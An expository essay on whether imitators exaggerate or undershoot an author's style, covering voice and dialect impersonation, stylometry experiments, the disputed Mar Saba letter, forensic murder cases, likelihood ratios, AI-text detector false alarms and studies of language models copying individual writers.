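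This fits the idea that exaggeration can make a copy easier to recognise but less like the target, as in peak shift. But "caricature" here describes how the impersonators worked, and a performance from memory needn't exaggerate anything. It might include more of the target's favourite mannerisms, each at its normal strength. Distinguishing these possibilities would require acoustic measurements of the target, the copy and the impersonator's ordinary voice, not just ratings.

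Stevenage and colleagues tested how well impersonators fool people. They played 54 students short clips of 12 celebrities, of professional impersonators, and of other celebrities matched for sex, age and accent. The students judged whether two clips came from the same person, whether a clip was really the named celebrity, and which of two clips was the celebrity. They made more mistakes with impersonators than with the matched voices, but still did better than chance on all three tasks. The impersonators also tended to talk about the same subjects as their targets, so some of the mistakes may be due more to the words than to the voice.

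### Dialects

Imitating a dialect involves copying its grammar and vocabulary as well as its sounds. For *Imitating closely related varieties*, Schäfer, Leser and Cysouw (2016) ran an online survey in which 353 Germans listened to a short story in a variety they didn't speak natively: Belgian Dutch, Yiddish, or one of three German dialects. The participants then translated Standard German sentences into that variety. About 80% of the forms they produced were correct, but that figure includes forms that are the same in Standard German, which a participant could get right by changing nothing.

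Individual constructions are more informative. The Hessian recording had *dadavon*, which doubles the first syllable of Standard German *davon* ("about that"), and 43% of the people imitating Hessian doubled it too. The Low German and Belgian Dutch recordings split the word, putting *da* early in the sentence and *von* at the end. Only 6% of the people imitating Low German and 3% of those imitating Belgian Dutch did the same. If we take the recordings as the target, imitators undershot in all three cases.

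The doubling may have done better because it is easy to notice, since it adds a syllable while the split only moves one. It may also have been more familiar. Doubling is common in everyday speech in Hesse, and Schäfer and colleagues found that participants from there had almost no trouble with it.

Participants could have overshot by using the doubled form when imitating dialects that lack it, but none did. About 10% of the Alemannic imitations contained the doubled form, although the Alemannic recording didn't. Some speakers in that region use it, though, so these participants may have been drawing on real knowledge.

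A second study by Schäfer and colleagues looks at imitation for an audience. In the 18th and 19th centuries, German writers often gave Jewish characters mock-Yiddish speech, which served anti-Semitic stereotypes. The researchers examined 53 such texts by Christian authors, dating from 1711 to 1948, and found 56 grammatical features that differ from Standard German. All 56 exist in some variety related to German, and most exist in Yiddish, so the writers weren't inventing forms. But no single variety has all of them. When the researchers grouped texts by similarity, the fictional Yiddish clustered separately from real Yiddish.

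A writer could therefore get each feature right and still be recognizable as an imitator from the combination. This resembles caricature, since the writers gave one character more distinctive speech features than any real speaker would have. To call it overshoot, we would also need to know how often real speakers used each form.

### Volunteers imitating Cormac McCarthy

The most studied written imitations are of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited 45 people online, most of whom had no experience of professional writing or stylometry. Each sent in about 6,500 words of their own formal prose. They then read a 2,500-word extract from McCarthy's *The Road* and wrote about 500 words describing their day in his style, in the third person.

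Up to 67% of the imitations passed as McCarthy's work, depending on the method. One method used only nine crude measures, such as sentence length and syllables per word, and another used choices between synonyms. A third method, with 557 features, misattributed imitations to McCarthy only about half as often as these two. Brennan and colleagues suggest that the volunteers mostly changed things that the nine measures capture. If so, the volunteers' success against that method reflects its narrow range as much as their skill.

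The volunteers used shorter sentences, more verbs and more personal pronouns than in their own formal prose. These changes can't be turned into shift scores, because Brennan and colleagues didn't compare them with McCarthy's rates. The baseline is also a poor match, because anybody who switches from a college essay to a third-person account of getting out of bed will write "he" or "she" more often, even without imitating McCarthy.

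The missing comparison with McCarthy comes from Pearl and Steyvers (2012), in *Detecting authorship deception*. They took 12 imitations from an earlier version of the experiment and set them beside 25 samples of his writing and the imitators' ordinary prose:

| Marker | What the imitators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | Moved towards McCarthy but not far enough | Undershoot |
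| Share of verbs | Moved towards McCarthy but not far enough | Undershoot |
| Share of adjectives | Stayed closer to their own habits | Undershoot or leakage |
| Variety of vocabulary | Stayed closer to their own habits | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because Pearl and Steyvers measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because more of its words are repeats. The imitations averaged 497 words and the McCarthy samples 3,210, so the McCarthy samples would have scored lower even if they were compared with a short passage by McCarthy himself.

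Text length also undermines their most striking result. Every method they tried separated the imitations from McCarthy's own writing without error, but the total number of words was one of the 81 features, and a program could have separated the texts using that alone. The results for sentence length and verbs are more trustworthy because neither necessarily changes with text length.

Some imitators seem to have misjudged McCarthy's use of adjectives. Volunteers told Brennan and colleagues that they had tried to use "descriptive and grim language". Pearl and Steyvers found a lower share of adjectives in McCarthy's prose than in the imitators' ordinary writing, though readers may still find his prose descriptive. Someone who added adjectives to sound like him would therefore be moving away from his style rather than exaggerating a habit he has.

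Imitators also keep some of their own writing habits. In the 2012 experiment, programs trying to identify who had written an imitation did no better than chance. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated it with a control group, which the original lacked. They randomly assigned people to describe their neighbourhood either normally or in McCarthy's style. With ten candidates, and so a 10% chance of guessing correctly, their main program identified the writer of 37% of the normal texts and 22% of the imitations. Imitating McCarthy therefore hid people to some extent. But the low figure for the normal texts shows that a new topic and type of writing were already making writers hard to identify, and the program still identified imitators at about twice the rate of guessing.

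### Can a program recognise imitation in general?

An examiner usually doesn't know who the imitator is, so it would help if imitations had something in common. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a program to sort texts into ordinary writing, imitations, and attempts to hide one's style without copying anyone. They used 68 writers, including the original 12. The program identified 83% of the McCarthy imitations, and 87% of the texts it labelled as imitations were imitations.

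The words that best identified the imitations included "he", "she", "her" and "herself", as one would expect in third-person accounts of somebody's day. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have detected the topic. One of their arguments against this is that most of the identifying words were function words, but third-person pronouns are function words too.

The top word on the list was "whats", without an apostrophe. McCarthy leaves the apostrophe out of some words, such as "dont", but keeps it in others, such as "I'm", so an imitator who dropped every apostrophe would overshoot. This may explain why "whats" topped the list, but the word was also telltale in texts whose writers were only hiding their style, and the researchers didn't compare the imitators' rate with McCarthy's.

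A better test of whether imitations share a signature is to run the program on other people's imitations of other authors. Afroz and colleagues collected 33 winning entries, many by professional writers, from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. The program trained on McCarthy imitations classified only 57% of these entries as imitations. A program trained instead on the contest entries and genuine extracts identified 94% of the imitations, but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the genuine extracts. The differences between imitations and originals seem to depend heavily on the author and the task.

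A program also matched the contest winners' imitations to the intended author more often than the volunteers'. It assigned each imitation to McCarthy, Hemingway or Faulkner, and was correct for about 84% of the Hemingway entries and 67% of the Faulkner entries, compared with 47% of the volunteers' McCarthy imitations. This is compatible with the high detection rate because the program chose among only three authors, and an entry can be closer to Hemingway than to Faulkner while still being easy to tell from real Hemingway.

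These entries are parodies, and some clearly exaggerate. One Hemingway winner fits a war, a Red Cross nurse, absinthe and a safari into one short paragraph, and the hunter's kills include nine penguins. Hemingway spread his typical subjects over a career, so packing them this densely is surely an overshoot, though nobody has measured it. Style is harder to judge by eye. A Faulkner winner describes Piglet, from the Winnie-the-Pooh stories, standing still in one sentence of more than a hundred words. Faulkner wrote longer sentences, even though this one looks like a caricature of them.

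A book-length imitation is a more serious test because the writer has to keep it up for much longer. Gilbert Adair wrote a sequel to Lewis Carroll's *Alice* stories, and Harold Somers and Fiona Tweedie compared it with the originals in 2003. Afroz and colleagues describe the results of that comparison as mixed.

### Who exaggerates, and what?

Large overshoots are possible even in a dull laboratory task. One of Schertz's 133 participants exaggerated the 100-millisecond difference to more than 150 milliseconds for both p and t. This was very unusual, since the average was about 27 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 27, and even a perfect copy would have been nearly three standard deviations above it.

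Some evidence suggests that certain people are strong imitators in general. When Schertz's participants were deliberately imitating, those who went further on one consonant usually went further on the other too (a correlation of 0.86). The link between consonants and vowels was weaker, at 0.42 to 0.48, and Zhang and Schertz found no clear link between them in a smaller experiment. So if Mira overuses exclamation marks when she imitates Tom, she may well overuse his question marks too, but the length of her sentences is harder to predict.

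The features people exaggerated in these examples were easy to notice and easy to add. The New York r's are the only case here in which researchers measured a whole group going past its apparent target. Those speakers could easily pronounce an r and knew that doing so was respectable. The impersonators' prominent features and the parodist's safari were also easy to notice and add. Being noticeable isn't enough, though, since the McCarthy imitators undershot on sentence length, which is fairly easy to notice too.

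Whether people exaggerate may depend on whether they have an audience. An impersonator wants people to recognise the target quickly, while a volunteer in an experiment only has to produce something acceptable. But performers also have more skill, choose their own targets and often work from memory, and none of these experiments separates those influences. What the guests at Mira's party should look for therefore depends on what she was trying to do. If she was playing for laughs, they could reasonably look for too many exclamation marks. If she was trying to pass as Tom, the human evidence gives them more reason to look for habits of his that she copied too weakly and habits of her own that she forgot to hide.

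## How strong is the evidence when a disputed text looks too typical?

An excess of typical features is usually weak evidence of imitation on its own. Its strength depends on how imitators behave, how much the supposed author's writing varies, and how likely a fake was before anyone looked at the style. All three matter in a long dispute over whether an early Christian theologian wrote a letter attributed to him.

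### The letter that sounded too much like Clement

In 1958 the historian Morton Smith was cataloguing manuscripts at Mar Saba, a monastery near Jerusalem. On the blank pages at the back of a printed book, he found two and a half pages of handwritten Greek. Experts later judged the handwriting to be from the 18th century. The heading named the author as Clement of Alexandria, who lived from about 150 to 215. In the letter, Clement answers a question about a secret version of the Gospel of Mark and quotes two passages from it. Smith photographed the pages and put the book back. Nobody has ever tested the ink or paper, and the pages have been missing since about 1990.

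Most specialists on Clement accepted the letter, partly because it sounded like him. In 1995 Andrew Criddle argued that it sounded too much like him. His argument concerns the rarest words in Clement's surviving works, those that occur there only once. Going by *1995 Andrew Criddle Paper* (2025), a blog post about his article, and *From Stalemate to Deadlock*, Timo Paananen's 2012 review of the debate, it runs roughly as follows:

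1. A newly found text by Clement should contain some words that appear nowhere else in his works, and some that appear there exactly once.
2. The new words should usually outnumber the repeats of once-only words.
3. In the letter, the repeats outnumber the new words.
4. A forger who collected rare words from Clement's works, and avoided words that Clement never used, would produce this pattern.
5. The letter is therefore more likely to be an imitation.

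The expectation that new words should outnumber repeats comes from a model of writing by Herbert Simon, better known as an economist. In the simplest version, each word a writer adds is either new, with a small fixed probability α, or a repeat of a word picked at random from everything written so far. After *N* words of text the writer has used about αN different words, and the model predicts that about half of them have occurred only once. These fill αN/2 of the *N* places in the text, so the chance that the next word repeats one of them is about

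$$\frac{\alpha N / 2}{N} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

New words should therefore turn up about twice as often as repeats of once-only words.

Suppose a letter contains 15 words of these two kinds. We would expect about 10 new words and 5 repeats, but we find 5 new words and 10 repeats. If each word has a one-in-three chance of being a repeat, 10 or more repeats would occur by luck less than 1% of the time.

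On Criddle's account, the letter overlaps too much with Clement's existing vocabulary, and even a word he used only once counts toward that overlap. Real authors keep using words they haven't used before, while a nervous forger might check every word against the genuine works. Such checking became much easier in 1936, when Otto Stählin published a concordance, an alphabetical index of Clement's vocabulary.

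### Replies to Criddle

The statisticians Andrew Solow and Woollcott Smith reworked the analysis in 2009. According to *From Stalemate to Deadlock*, they gave it a firmer basis and confirmed the calculation, but warned that Simon's model might be wrong and that Stählin's concordance was inaccurate about which words Clement used only once. A few such errors could matter a great deal. If the concordance in the invented example had missed a second use of three of the ten repeated words, those three would drop out of the count, leaving 7 repeats and 5 new words. The chance of at least that many repeats is about 7%, which is no longer very surprising.

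The model's weakest assumption is that writers pick words at random, when in practice rare words cluster by subject. If Clement returned to a heresy he had attacked elsewhere, he would reuse the unusual words that went with it. *1995 Andrew Criddle Paper* includes this among the standard replies, since the letter deals with some of Clement's favourite themes. It also lists the small sample, the possibility that the expected ratio changes with genre, and the lack of any independent check on how often rare words cluster in genuine texts. The genre problem is hard to fix because no other letter by Clement survives for comparison.

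Shakespeare's plays give some idea of how much one author can vary. By an old count, the number of words per page that appear in none of his other plays ranges from 3.4 in one play to 10.4 in *Hamlet*. Someone who knew all the other plays and then discovered the one with 3.4 might find its lack of new words suspicious. Criddle used a different ratio, but this range makes half of his pattern look less strange. Critics also point out that the method identified only three of seven poems correctly when tested on Shakespeare.

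A different reply accepts Criddle's result but disputes what follows from it. The blog post *Critiquing Carlson, part 3* (2010) calls his analysis perhaps the best evidence against Clement's authorship, but points out that the imitator could have been ancient. In *The Gospel Hoax* (2005), the lawyer Stephen Carlson treated the analysis as having settled that Clement didn't write the letter, looked for the forger, and concluded that it was Morton Smith. Even a perfect version of Criddle's test couldn't support that conclusion, because a fifth-century admirer of Clement and a twentieth-century professor might both overuse Clement's vocabulary.

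Studies of the handwriting haven't settled the matter either. Venetia Anastasopoulou, a Greek handwriting expert, compared the letter with Smith's own Greek and concluded that he very probably couldn't have written it. *An Eighteenth Century Manuscript* finds the script indistinguishable from genuine handwriting of that period. But the palaeographer Agamemnon Tselikas, whose report Bible History Daily summarises, sees signs of forgery or imitation. Peter Jeffery, who believes the letter is a modern fake, points out that the handwriting can't be older than the 17th-century book that contains it, so no study of the script can prove that the text is ancient.

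Scholars still disagree about who wrote the letter. Paananen concluded in a 2019 dissertation that it is genuine (University of Helsinki, *Doctoral dissertation*). More recently, Geoffrey Smith and Brent Landau have argued that a monk wrote it in Clement's name centuries after his death, which would make it an imitation but not a modern hoax. Criddle's result is a modest reason to doubt that Clement wrote the letter, but it doesn't help identify who else might have.

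Morton Smith spent two years comparing the letter with Clement's works word by word and took the many similarities as a sign of authenticity, while Criddle took one kind of similarity as a sign of forgery. To know when resemblance stops being evidence of authenticity, we would need to know how closely imitations of Clement usually resemble him, and nobody has a collection of fake Clement letters to measure.

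### A murderer's semicolons

Investigators in criminal cases have an advantage because they often have a suspect whose ordinary writing they can examine. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too.

Published accounts differ on what identified Jamie as the writer. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, mention only that Jamie and Debbie used semicolons in different grammatical roles. Roemling and Grieve (2024) give a fuller account in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, and Jack Grieve was one of the two linguists who worked on the case. In their own emails, Jamie used relatively few semicolons and Debbie used many. The disputed emails had far more than the analysts had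 ever seen in Debbie's, but the semicolons had the same grammatical roles as in Jamie's writing.

The frequency of the semicolons was an overshoot, and this is a rare case in which the imitator's baseline is known. There was also leakage in the grammar, because Jamie had noticed how many semicolons Debbie used but not what she used them for.

The grammar of the semicolons was a more useful clue than their rate. Roemling and Grieve say that the semicolons were hard to interpret at first. Judged by rate alone, the disputed emails were even further from Jamie's than from Debbie's. Debbie might have started using more semicolons while she was away, but she was unlikely to have also switched to her husband's way of using them at the same time.

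Text messages provide similar cases. After Jenny Nicholl disappeared in 2005, someone sent messages from her phone, and David Hodgson was the suspect. Grant explains in *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers* that Nicholl's known messages differed less from one another than from Hodgson's, and that the disputed messages were closer to his style than to hers, which is again evidence of leakage. Zeng and Nini mention two more murders in which the killer sent messages from the victim's phone, those of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Amanda Birks in 2009.

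Roemling and Grieve also describe a ransom note whose author misspelled "can" as "kan" but spelled harder words correctly. Poor spellers tend to have trouble with harder words first, so this looked like someone pretending to be less educated than they were. An expression he evidently hadn't thought to hide identified the writer. He called the strip of grass beside the road "the devil strip", which people say mainly around Akron, Ohio.

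These cases are better evidence of how impersonators fail than of how often they do. A killer who copied his victim's messages perfectly might never be tried, and his case wouldn't appear in an article about killers caught by linguists. Even among these failed impersonations, only the Starbuck case involved a clear overshoot, and there the exaggeration had to be combined with another clue.

### From a marker to a probability

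The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such a clue. It is the probability of the evidence if the text is an imitation, divided by its probability if the text is genuine, so a ratio above 1 favours imitation and one below 1 favours authenticity. Suppose an author averages 4 semicolons per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between texts, while imitators average 7, with a standard deviation of 3 because some exaggerate wildly and others barely try. If both follow bell curves, the ratio at any given rate is the height of the imitators' curve divided by the height of the author's.

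For a text with 8 semicolons per 1,000 words, the calculation is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8-7}{3}\right)^2}}{\frac{1}{1.5}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8-4}{1.5}\right)^2}} = \frac{0.315}{0.019} \approx 17$$

The evidence is about 17 times as probable if the text is an imitation as it is if the text is genuine. The odds that the text is an imitation also depend on how likely that was to begin with, so they aren't necessarily 17 to 1. If only 1 in 100 texts of this sort are imitations, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by the ratio (16.6 before rounding) gives odds of 16.6 to 99, or a probability of about 14%.

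The table gives the results for some other rates, and for someone who initially thought the text was as likely to be fake as genuine.

| Semicolons per 1,000 words | Likelihood ratio | Chance of imitation if 1 in 100 are fake | Chance of imitation if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.1% | 53% |
| 8 | 17 | 14% | 94% |
| 10 | 900 | 90% | 99.9% |

A text that exactly matches the author's average semicolon rate gives a ratio of about 0.3, which is mild support for authenticity. This marker can't provide much stronger support, because many imitators also come close to the author's average. The ratio never falls below about 0.26, which favours authenticity by about 4 to 1. The evidence for imitation has no such limit, because the ratio keeps rising as the semicolon rate increases.

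The ratio of 900 may be too high. It depends on the author almost never reaching 10 semicolons, and a bell curve fitted to a few dozen ordinary texts is a poor guide to how often unusual ones occur. If even one in 200 of the author's texts is unusual, the true ratio could be far smaller.

The two right-hand columns help explain why scholars can reasonably disagree about the Mar Saba letter. A historian who thinks forged letters of Clement are rare could accept that the vocabulary is peculiar and still believe the letter is genuine. A colleague who already distrusts the story of its discovery might regard the same peculiarity as nearly conclusive evidence of forgery. But a scholar whose distrust came partly from the style shouldn't count the style again as further evidence.

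A less obvious assumption is that imitators exaggerate at all. In experiments, people trying to copy a writer or a voice have mostly changed their own style too little. Suppose that imitators of this author average 3 semicolons instead of 7, with the same standard deviation as the author, 1.5. A text with 8 would then be about seven times as probable from the author as from an imitator. The semicolons would be evidence for authenticity rather than against it, though 8 would be a surprising number from either writer. An examiner who testifies that a text is "too typical" therefore needs evidence about real imitators, preferably people who had the same motive and a similar amount of the author's writing to copy.

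Forensic software handles this by learning from examples. Zeng and Nini describe programs that give each disputed text a similarity score, then convert the score into a likelihood ratio using pairs of texts with known authors. Such programs usually compare "same author" with "different author". That comparison doesn't quite fit cases of suspected imitation, because most different authors aren't trying to sound like the supposed author. A program trained only on ordinary differences between authors may classify a careful imitation as genuine, although researchers disagree about how easily language models can produce text that causes this error.

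### How genuine texts come to look suspicious

Authors often vary more than their known texts suggest. The known texts in the example might all come from one magazine and a single decade, and a private letter the author wrote twenty years later could easily have twice as many semicolons. If the author's true standard deviation is 2.5 instead of 1.5, the likelihood ratio for a text with 8 semicolons falls from 17 to just under 3. Analysts can correct for this by comparing the disputed text with genuine ones of the same genre and from around the same time. That is impossible for Clement, but the analysts in the Debbie Starbuck case at least had real emails.

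People also exaggerate their own styles. If Tom heard about the party game in which Mira imitated his emails, he might put ten exclamation marks in his next one as a joke. Novelists can slip into self-parody, and a writer whose readers love a particular mannerism has some reason to use it more. If a likelihood ratio allows only for the author's normal behaviour, all of this will count as evidence of forgery.

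Short texts weaken the evidence even when the author's habits never change. If an author's semicolons fall at random, at an average of 4 per 1,000 words, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 1.5 in texts of about 1,800 words and 3 in texts a quarter as long. The imitators' standard deviation also rises in the shorter texts, from 3 to about 4.6. In a text of roughly 450 words, a rate of 8 per 1,000 means three or four semicolons instead of the expected two, and gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

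Examiners can also fool themselves by choosing markers after they've seen the disputed text, as in the search for hidden clues in the Mar Saba letter. Carlson argued that a sentence about salt losing its savour implied free-flowing table salt, a modern invention of the Morton Salt Company, and that Morton Smith had therefore hidden his first name there. Francis Watson, who also thinks Smith forged the letter, doubted this but found different clues in the same lines. He linked a Greek verb for counterfeiting to "forge", and "forge" to "smith", and thought that some of the letters in another verb pointed to "Morton". *From Stalemate to Deadlock* remarks that they surely can't both be right.

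Neither clue is a marker of style, but a search for stylistic markers can mislead in the same way. Every text is unusual in some respect, so a reader looking for signs of imitation will probably find a few. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same kind of search would find something equally striking in a genuine text. Carlson and Watson could have tried their method on letters that Smith certainly didn't write. If they had found hidden references to him in those letters too, the clues in this one would be worthless.

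Linguists who read closely can find features that a prepared list would miss, but they also risk choosing features that suit the conclusion they expect. Few prepared lists would include the grammatical roles of semicolons, for example. Grant and Grieve (2022), in *The Starbuck Case*, distinguish between stylistic analysis, which usually draws up a list of features for each case, and stylometric analysis, which tends to use a list prepared in advance. To reduce the risk of bias, they divided the work between them and restricted which texts Grieve received as he did the analysis. They consider the restriction more effective, though they accept that it may never be possible to remove this kind of bias altogether.

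Testing many markers has much the same effect as choosing one afterwards. Suppose an examiner checks 20 independent markers and treats a text as suspicious if any of them reaches a level found in only 5% of the author's genuine texts. The chance that a genuine text triggers at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

With the 81 features that Pearl and Steyvers used on the McCarthy imitations, a genuine text would trigger about four false alarms on average. The examiner could require a much more extreme result on each feature, or fix a rule for combining the features and test it on texts not used to design it.

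The markers' likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the markers are independent. Two independent markers with a ratio of 17 each would give a combined ratio of about 290. If both measure the same habit, such as a fondness for long sentences with semicolons in the middle, the second adds almost nothing and the combined ratio is still close to 17. Defenders of the Mar Saba letter similarly object that its critics count a long list of doubtful clues as separate evidence, when many of them depend on already suspecting Smith.

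### How often do tests accuse genuine writers?

Even a good authorship test rejects a fair number of genuine texts. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared six style embeddings on thousands of pairs of human product reviews, each about 700 words long. The best one distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUROC of 0.96. If the distances within each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misjudge about 11% of the pairs in each group. By this rough estimate, about one in nine honest reviewers would appear not to have written their own review.

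The public encounters this problem mostly through detectors of AI-generated text, which people now use to accuse students and job applicants. Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, on the theory that language models choose likely words. They therefore flag writing that is too typical of writing in general, which can include honest work by people with a limited vocabulary. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged only about 12% of them on average.

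Some newer detectors are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one free one on a large and varied collection of texts. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to at most 0.5% of human texts without getting worse at catching machine text. Both results apply to particular detectors, writers and language models, so neither is a general error rate for detectors in use today.

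The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays with a detector that flags 0.5% of human essays and catches 90% of machine-written ones. If 100 are machine-written, the detector will catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 4 or 5 of the other 900, so about 1 accusation in 20 will be false. If only 10 are machine-written, it will catch 9 and wrongly flag about 5, so more than a third of the accused students will be innocent. If its false-alarm rate were 61%, as in the 2023 experiment, it would accuse about 600 innocent students while catching those 9.

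## Do language models exaggerate an author's style when asked to copy it?

Language models exaggerate some features of the authors they copy, but more often they fall short or keep their own style. They are convenient to study because a researcher can have the same model write hundreds of texts with an author to copy and hundreds without. Few experiments include the second set, though, so we often have to estimate the model's usual style or use a method that doesn't require knowing it.

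### Overdone speeches

The clearest exaggeration comes from an early experiment in which models copied a kind of speech rather than a person. In *PSST*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models turn news stories, encyclopedia articles and research abstracts into lively public speaking, then compared the results with real TED talks. They scored each text on how much it engages the audience, how emotional and vivid it is, and how much it sounds like spoken language. The source texts scored low and the models' versions generally scored higher than the TED talks, so the models overshot the style they were copying.

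These models were GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama, all long out of date. A longer prompt that warned against overdoing the style reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it. The exaggeration was greatest at the beginning and end of a text. Real speakers' style is also slightly stronger there, so the models exaggerated that pattern too.

The scores came from a small model trained on sentences that GPT-3.5 had written and rated at five strengths. It might therefore score text too highly for using devices common in language models' writing, although its rankings agreed fairly well with human judges' rankings (average correlation 0.79). The prompts also described the style instead of giving examples of it, which can lead a model to treat a tendency as a rule.

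### Copying whole sentences

Most people's style doesn't have a name, as "public speaking" does, so a model has to learn it from samples. Gupta and Ishihara tested this with 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, they gave six models three of that person's reviews and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Each model wrote four reviews per person, two from a short prompt and two from a longer one that listed aspects of style to imitate and banned copying sentences or phrases.

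One marker was how often a review repeats a sentence from the same person's other reviews word for word. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's real reviews with three others, they found 58 exact repeats in all. For each prompt, a model wrote only two reviews per person, and each of these faced three samples. That is two thirds as much text in which to find a repeat, so a fairer target is about 39. A model that had never seen the samples would hardly ever reproduce a sentence from them, which puts the baseline close to zero. The shift score is then simply the number of repeats divided by 39:

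| Model | Repeats, short prompt | Shift score | Repeats, long prompt | Shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 19 | 690 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 0.9 | 47 | 1.2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.08 |

Gemini overshot, copying nearly four sentences per review, whereas real reviewers repeated themselves about once every five reviews. The two GPT models and Claude undershot. DeepSeek and Grok were also below the human figure in the raw counts, but after the adjustment both were close to the target with the short prompt. The short prompt is the fairer test, because a low score with the long one may only mean that the model obeyed the ban. With the long prompt, Grok's repeats fell from 38 to 2, while Gemini's hardly changed.

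Gemini reused sentences from nearly every reviewer's samples. For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara took the generated sentence that most resembled one in the samples and scored the pair from 0 to 1 by the three-word sequences they shared. The average score was above 0.9 for Gemini and 0.33 for the reviewers' own writing. Gemini also adapted sentences to the new product. For example, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" became "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

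Writing a sentence once doesn't make it a habit, so Gemini was exaggerating how much the reviewer repeats herself rather than any particular trait, which isn't quite caricature. The letter attributed to Clement drew a similar complaint, that it overlaps too much with his known works. But Gemini's copying is much easier to check, because an examiner who has the same samples can find copied sentences with a simple text search.

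### How close do the copies get?

Gupta and Ishihara also measured distances between style embeddings. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A cut-off of 0.26 best separated the two groups. Gemini's imitations were about 0.30 from the samples, and 32.5% of them fell below the cut-off. Claude's were 0.38 away, and 2.5% fell below it. The other four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the prompt, and almost none of their reviews did.

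Those four models' reviews were less like the target's than a stranger's review usually is. An imitator who began as an ordinary reviewer and made no progress would be about 0.37 from the target, so these models either began with a style unlike most people's or exaggerated greatly. Distance alone can't distinguish the two. But caricatures of 100 different people should scatter in different directions, and these imitations mostly clustered by model, away from the human reviews, which points to leakage.

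A program that looked only at words and pairs of words correctly identified the writer of a review, either a human or one of the six models, about 87% of the time. It did worst on Gemini's reviews, which it most often misclassified as human, and this makes sense given how many human sentences they contain. Its most useful clues included contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the list of clues, presumably because some writers use straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, an imitator could remove some of the clues by replacing one kind of apostrophe with the other.

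Some reviewers were easier to copy than others. For five of the six models, imitations came closer when the person's own reviews were more alike, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The link was weaker for DeepSeek and may have been chance. Consistent writers do give an imitator a clearer pattern to follow, but some of this is arithmetic. With ordinary straight-line distances,

$$\text{average (copy to sample)}^2 = (\text{copy to author's centre})^2 + \text{average (sample to centre)}^2$$

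Suppose a copy is 4 units from the centre of an author's style. If the author's samples are all 1 unit from the centre, the average squared distance from the copy to the samples is 16 + 1 = 17. If they are all 3 units from the centre, it is 16 + 9 = 25, even though the copy is just as close to the centre. So the correlations probably overstate how much an author's consistency helps. An unusual style made no reliable difference, although it should give a caricaturist more to exaggerate.

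Wang and colleagues had models write both with and without samples of the author's writing, which provides the baseline that this experiment lacks. They trained programs on human texts to pick a text's author from a list, and counted a success if the right person was among the first five guesses. The figures for imitations below are averages over four models.

| Genre | Without samples | With five samples | Author's real texts | Share of the gap closed |
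|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 28% | 60% | 80% | 61% |
| Blogs | 18% | 40% | 96% | 29% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 30% | 90% | 15% |

The last column gives the programs' accuracy, which isn't a marker of style, so it isn't a shift score. In principle, the programs could also have failed to recognise some authors because the models exaggerated their styles. Still, the samples clearly moved the models towards the author's style but left them well short of it, especially in informal writing.

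Wang and colleagues tried two, four, six, eight and ten samples and found little change in any of their measures. With the numbers used earlier for Tom's emails, an imitator who sensibly allows for having seen only a few texts should raise her shift score from 0.61 with two samples to 0.88 with ten. The models evidently fell short for some reason other than a lack of examples, and the obvious candidate is a strong default style.

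### Too little repetition

Language models seem to have trouble copying the way people repeat themselves. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite an email, a set of text messages and a set of tweets in the styles of other people, and ran six authorship verification methods on the results. The simplest of their four kinds of prompt was a single sentence. In the others, the model wrote its own instructions, played an expert mimic with a checklist of features, or drafted several plans and versions and voted for the best.

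None of these prompts was consistently better than the simple one. Nearly all the average likelihood ratios favoured a different author, most strongly for tweets and least strongly for emails. One method, AdHominem, often gave results too close to neutral to be useful.

Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected ordinary texts by the wrong person. On emails, the rejection rate was 69% higher for LUAR, a neural network, and 40% higher for a simpler method that looks for shared sequences of nine characters. These increases partly reflect low starting rates. LUAR can't have rejected more than about 59% of the ordinary emails by the wrong person, because a 69% increase would then put its rate for imitations above 100%. Two of the other methods did slightly worse on the imitations.

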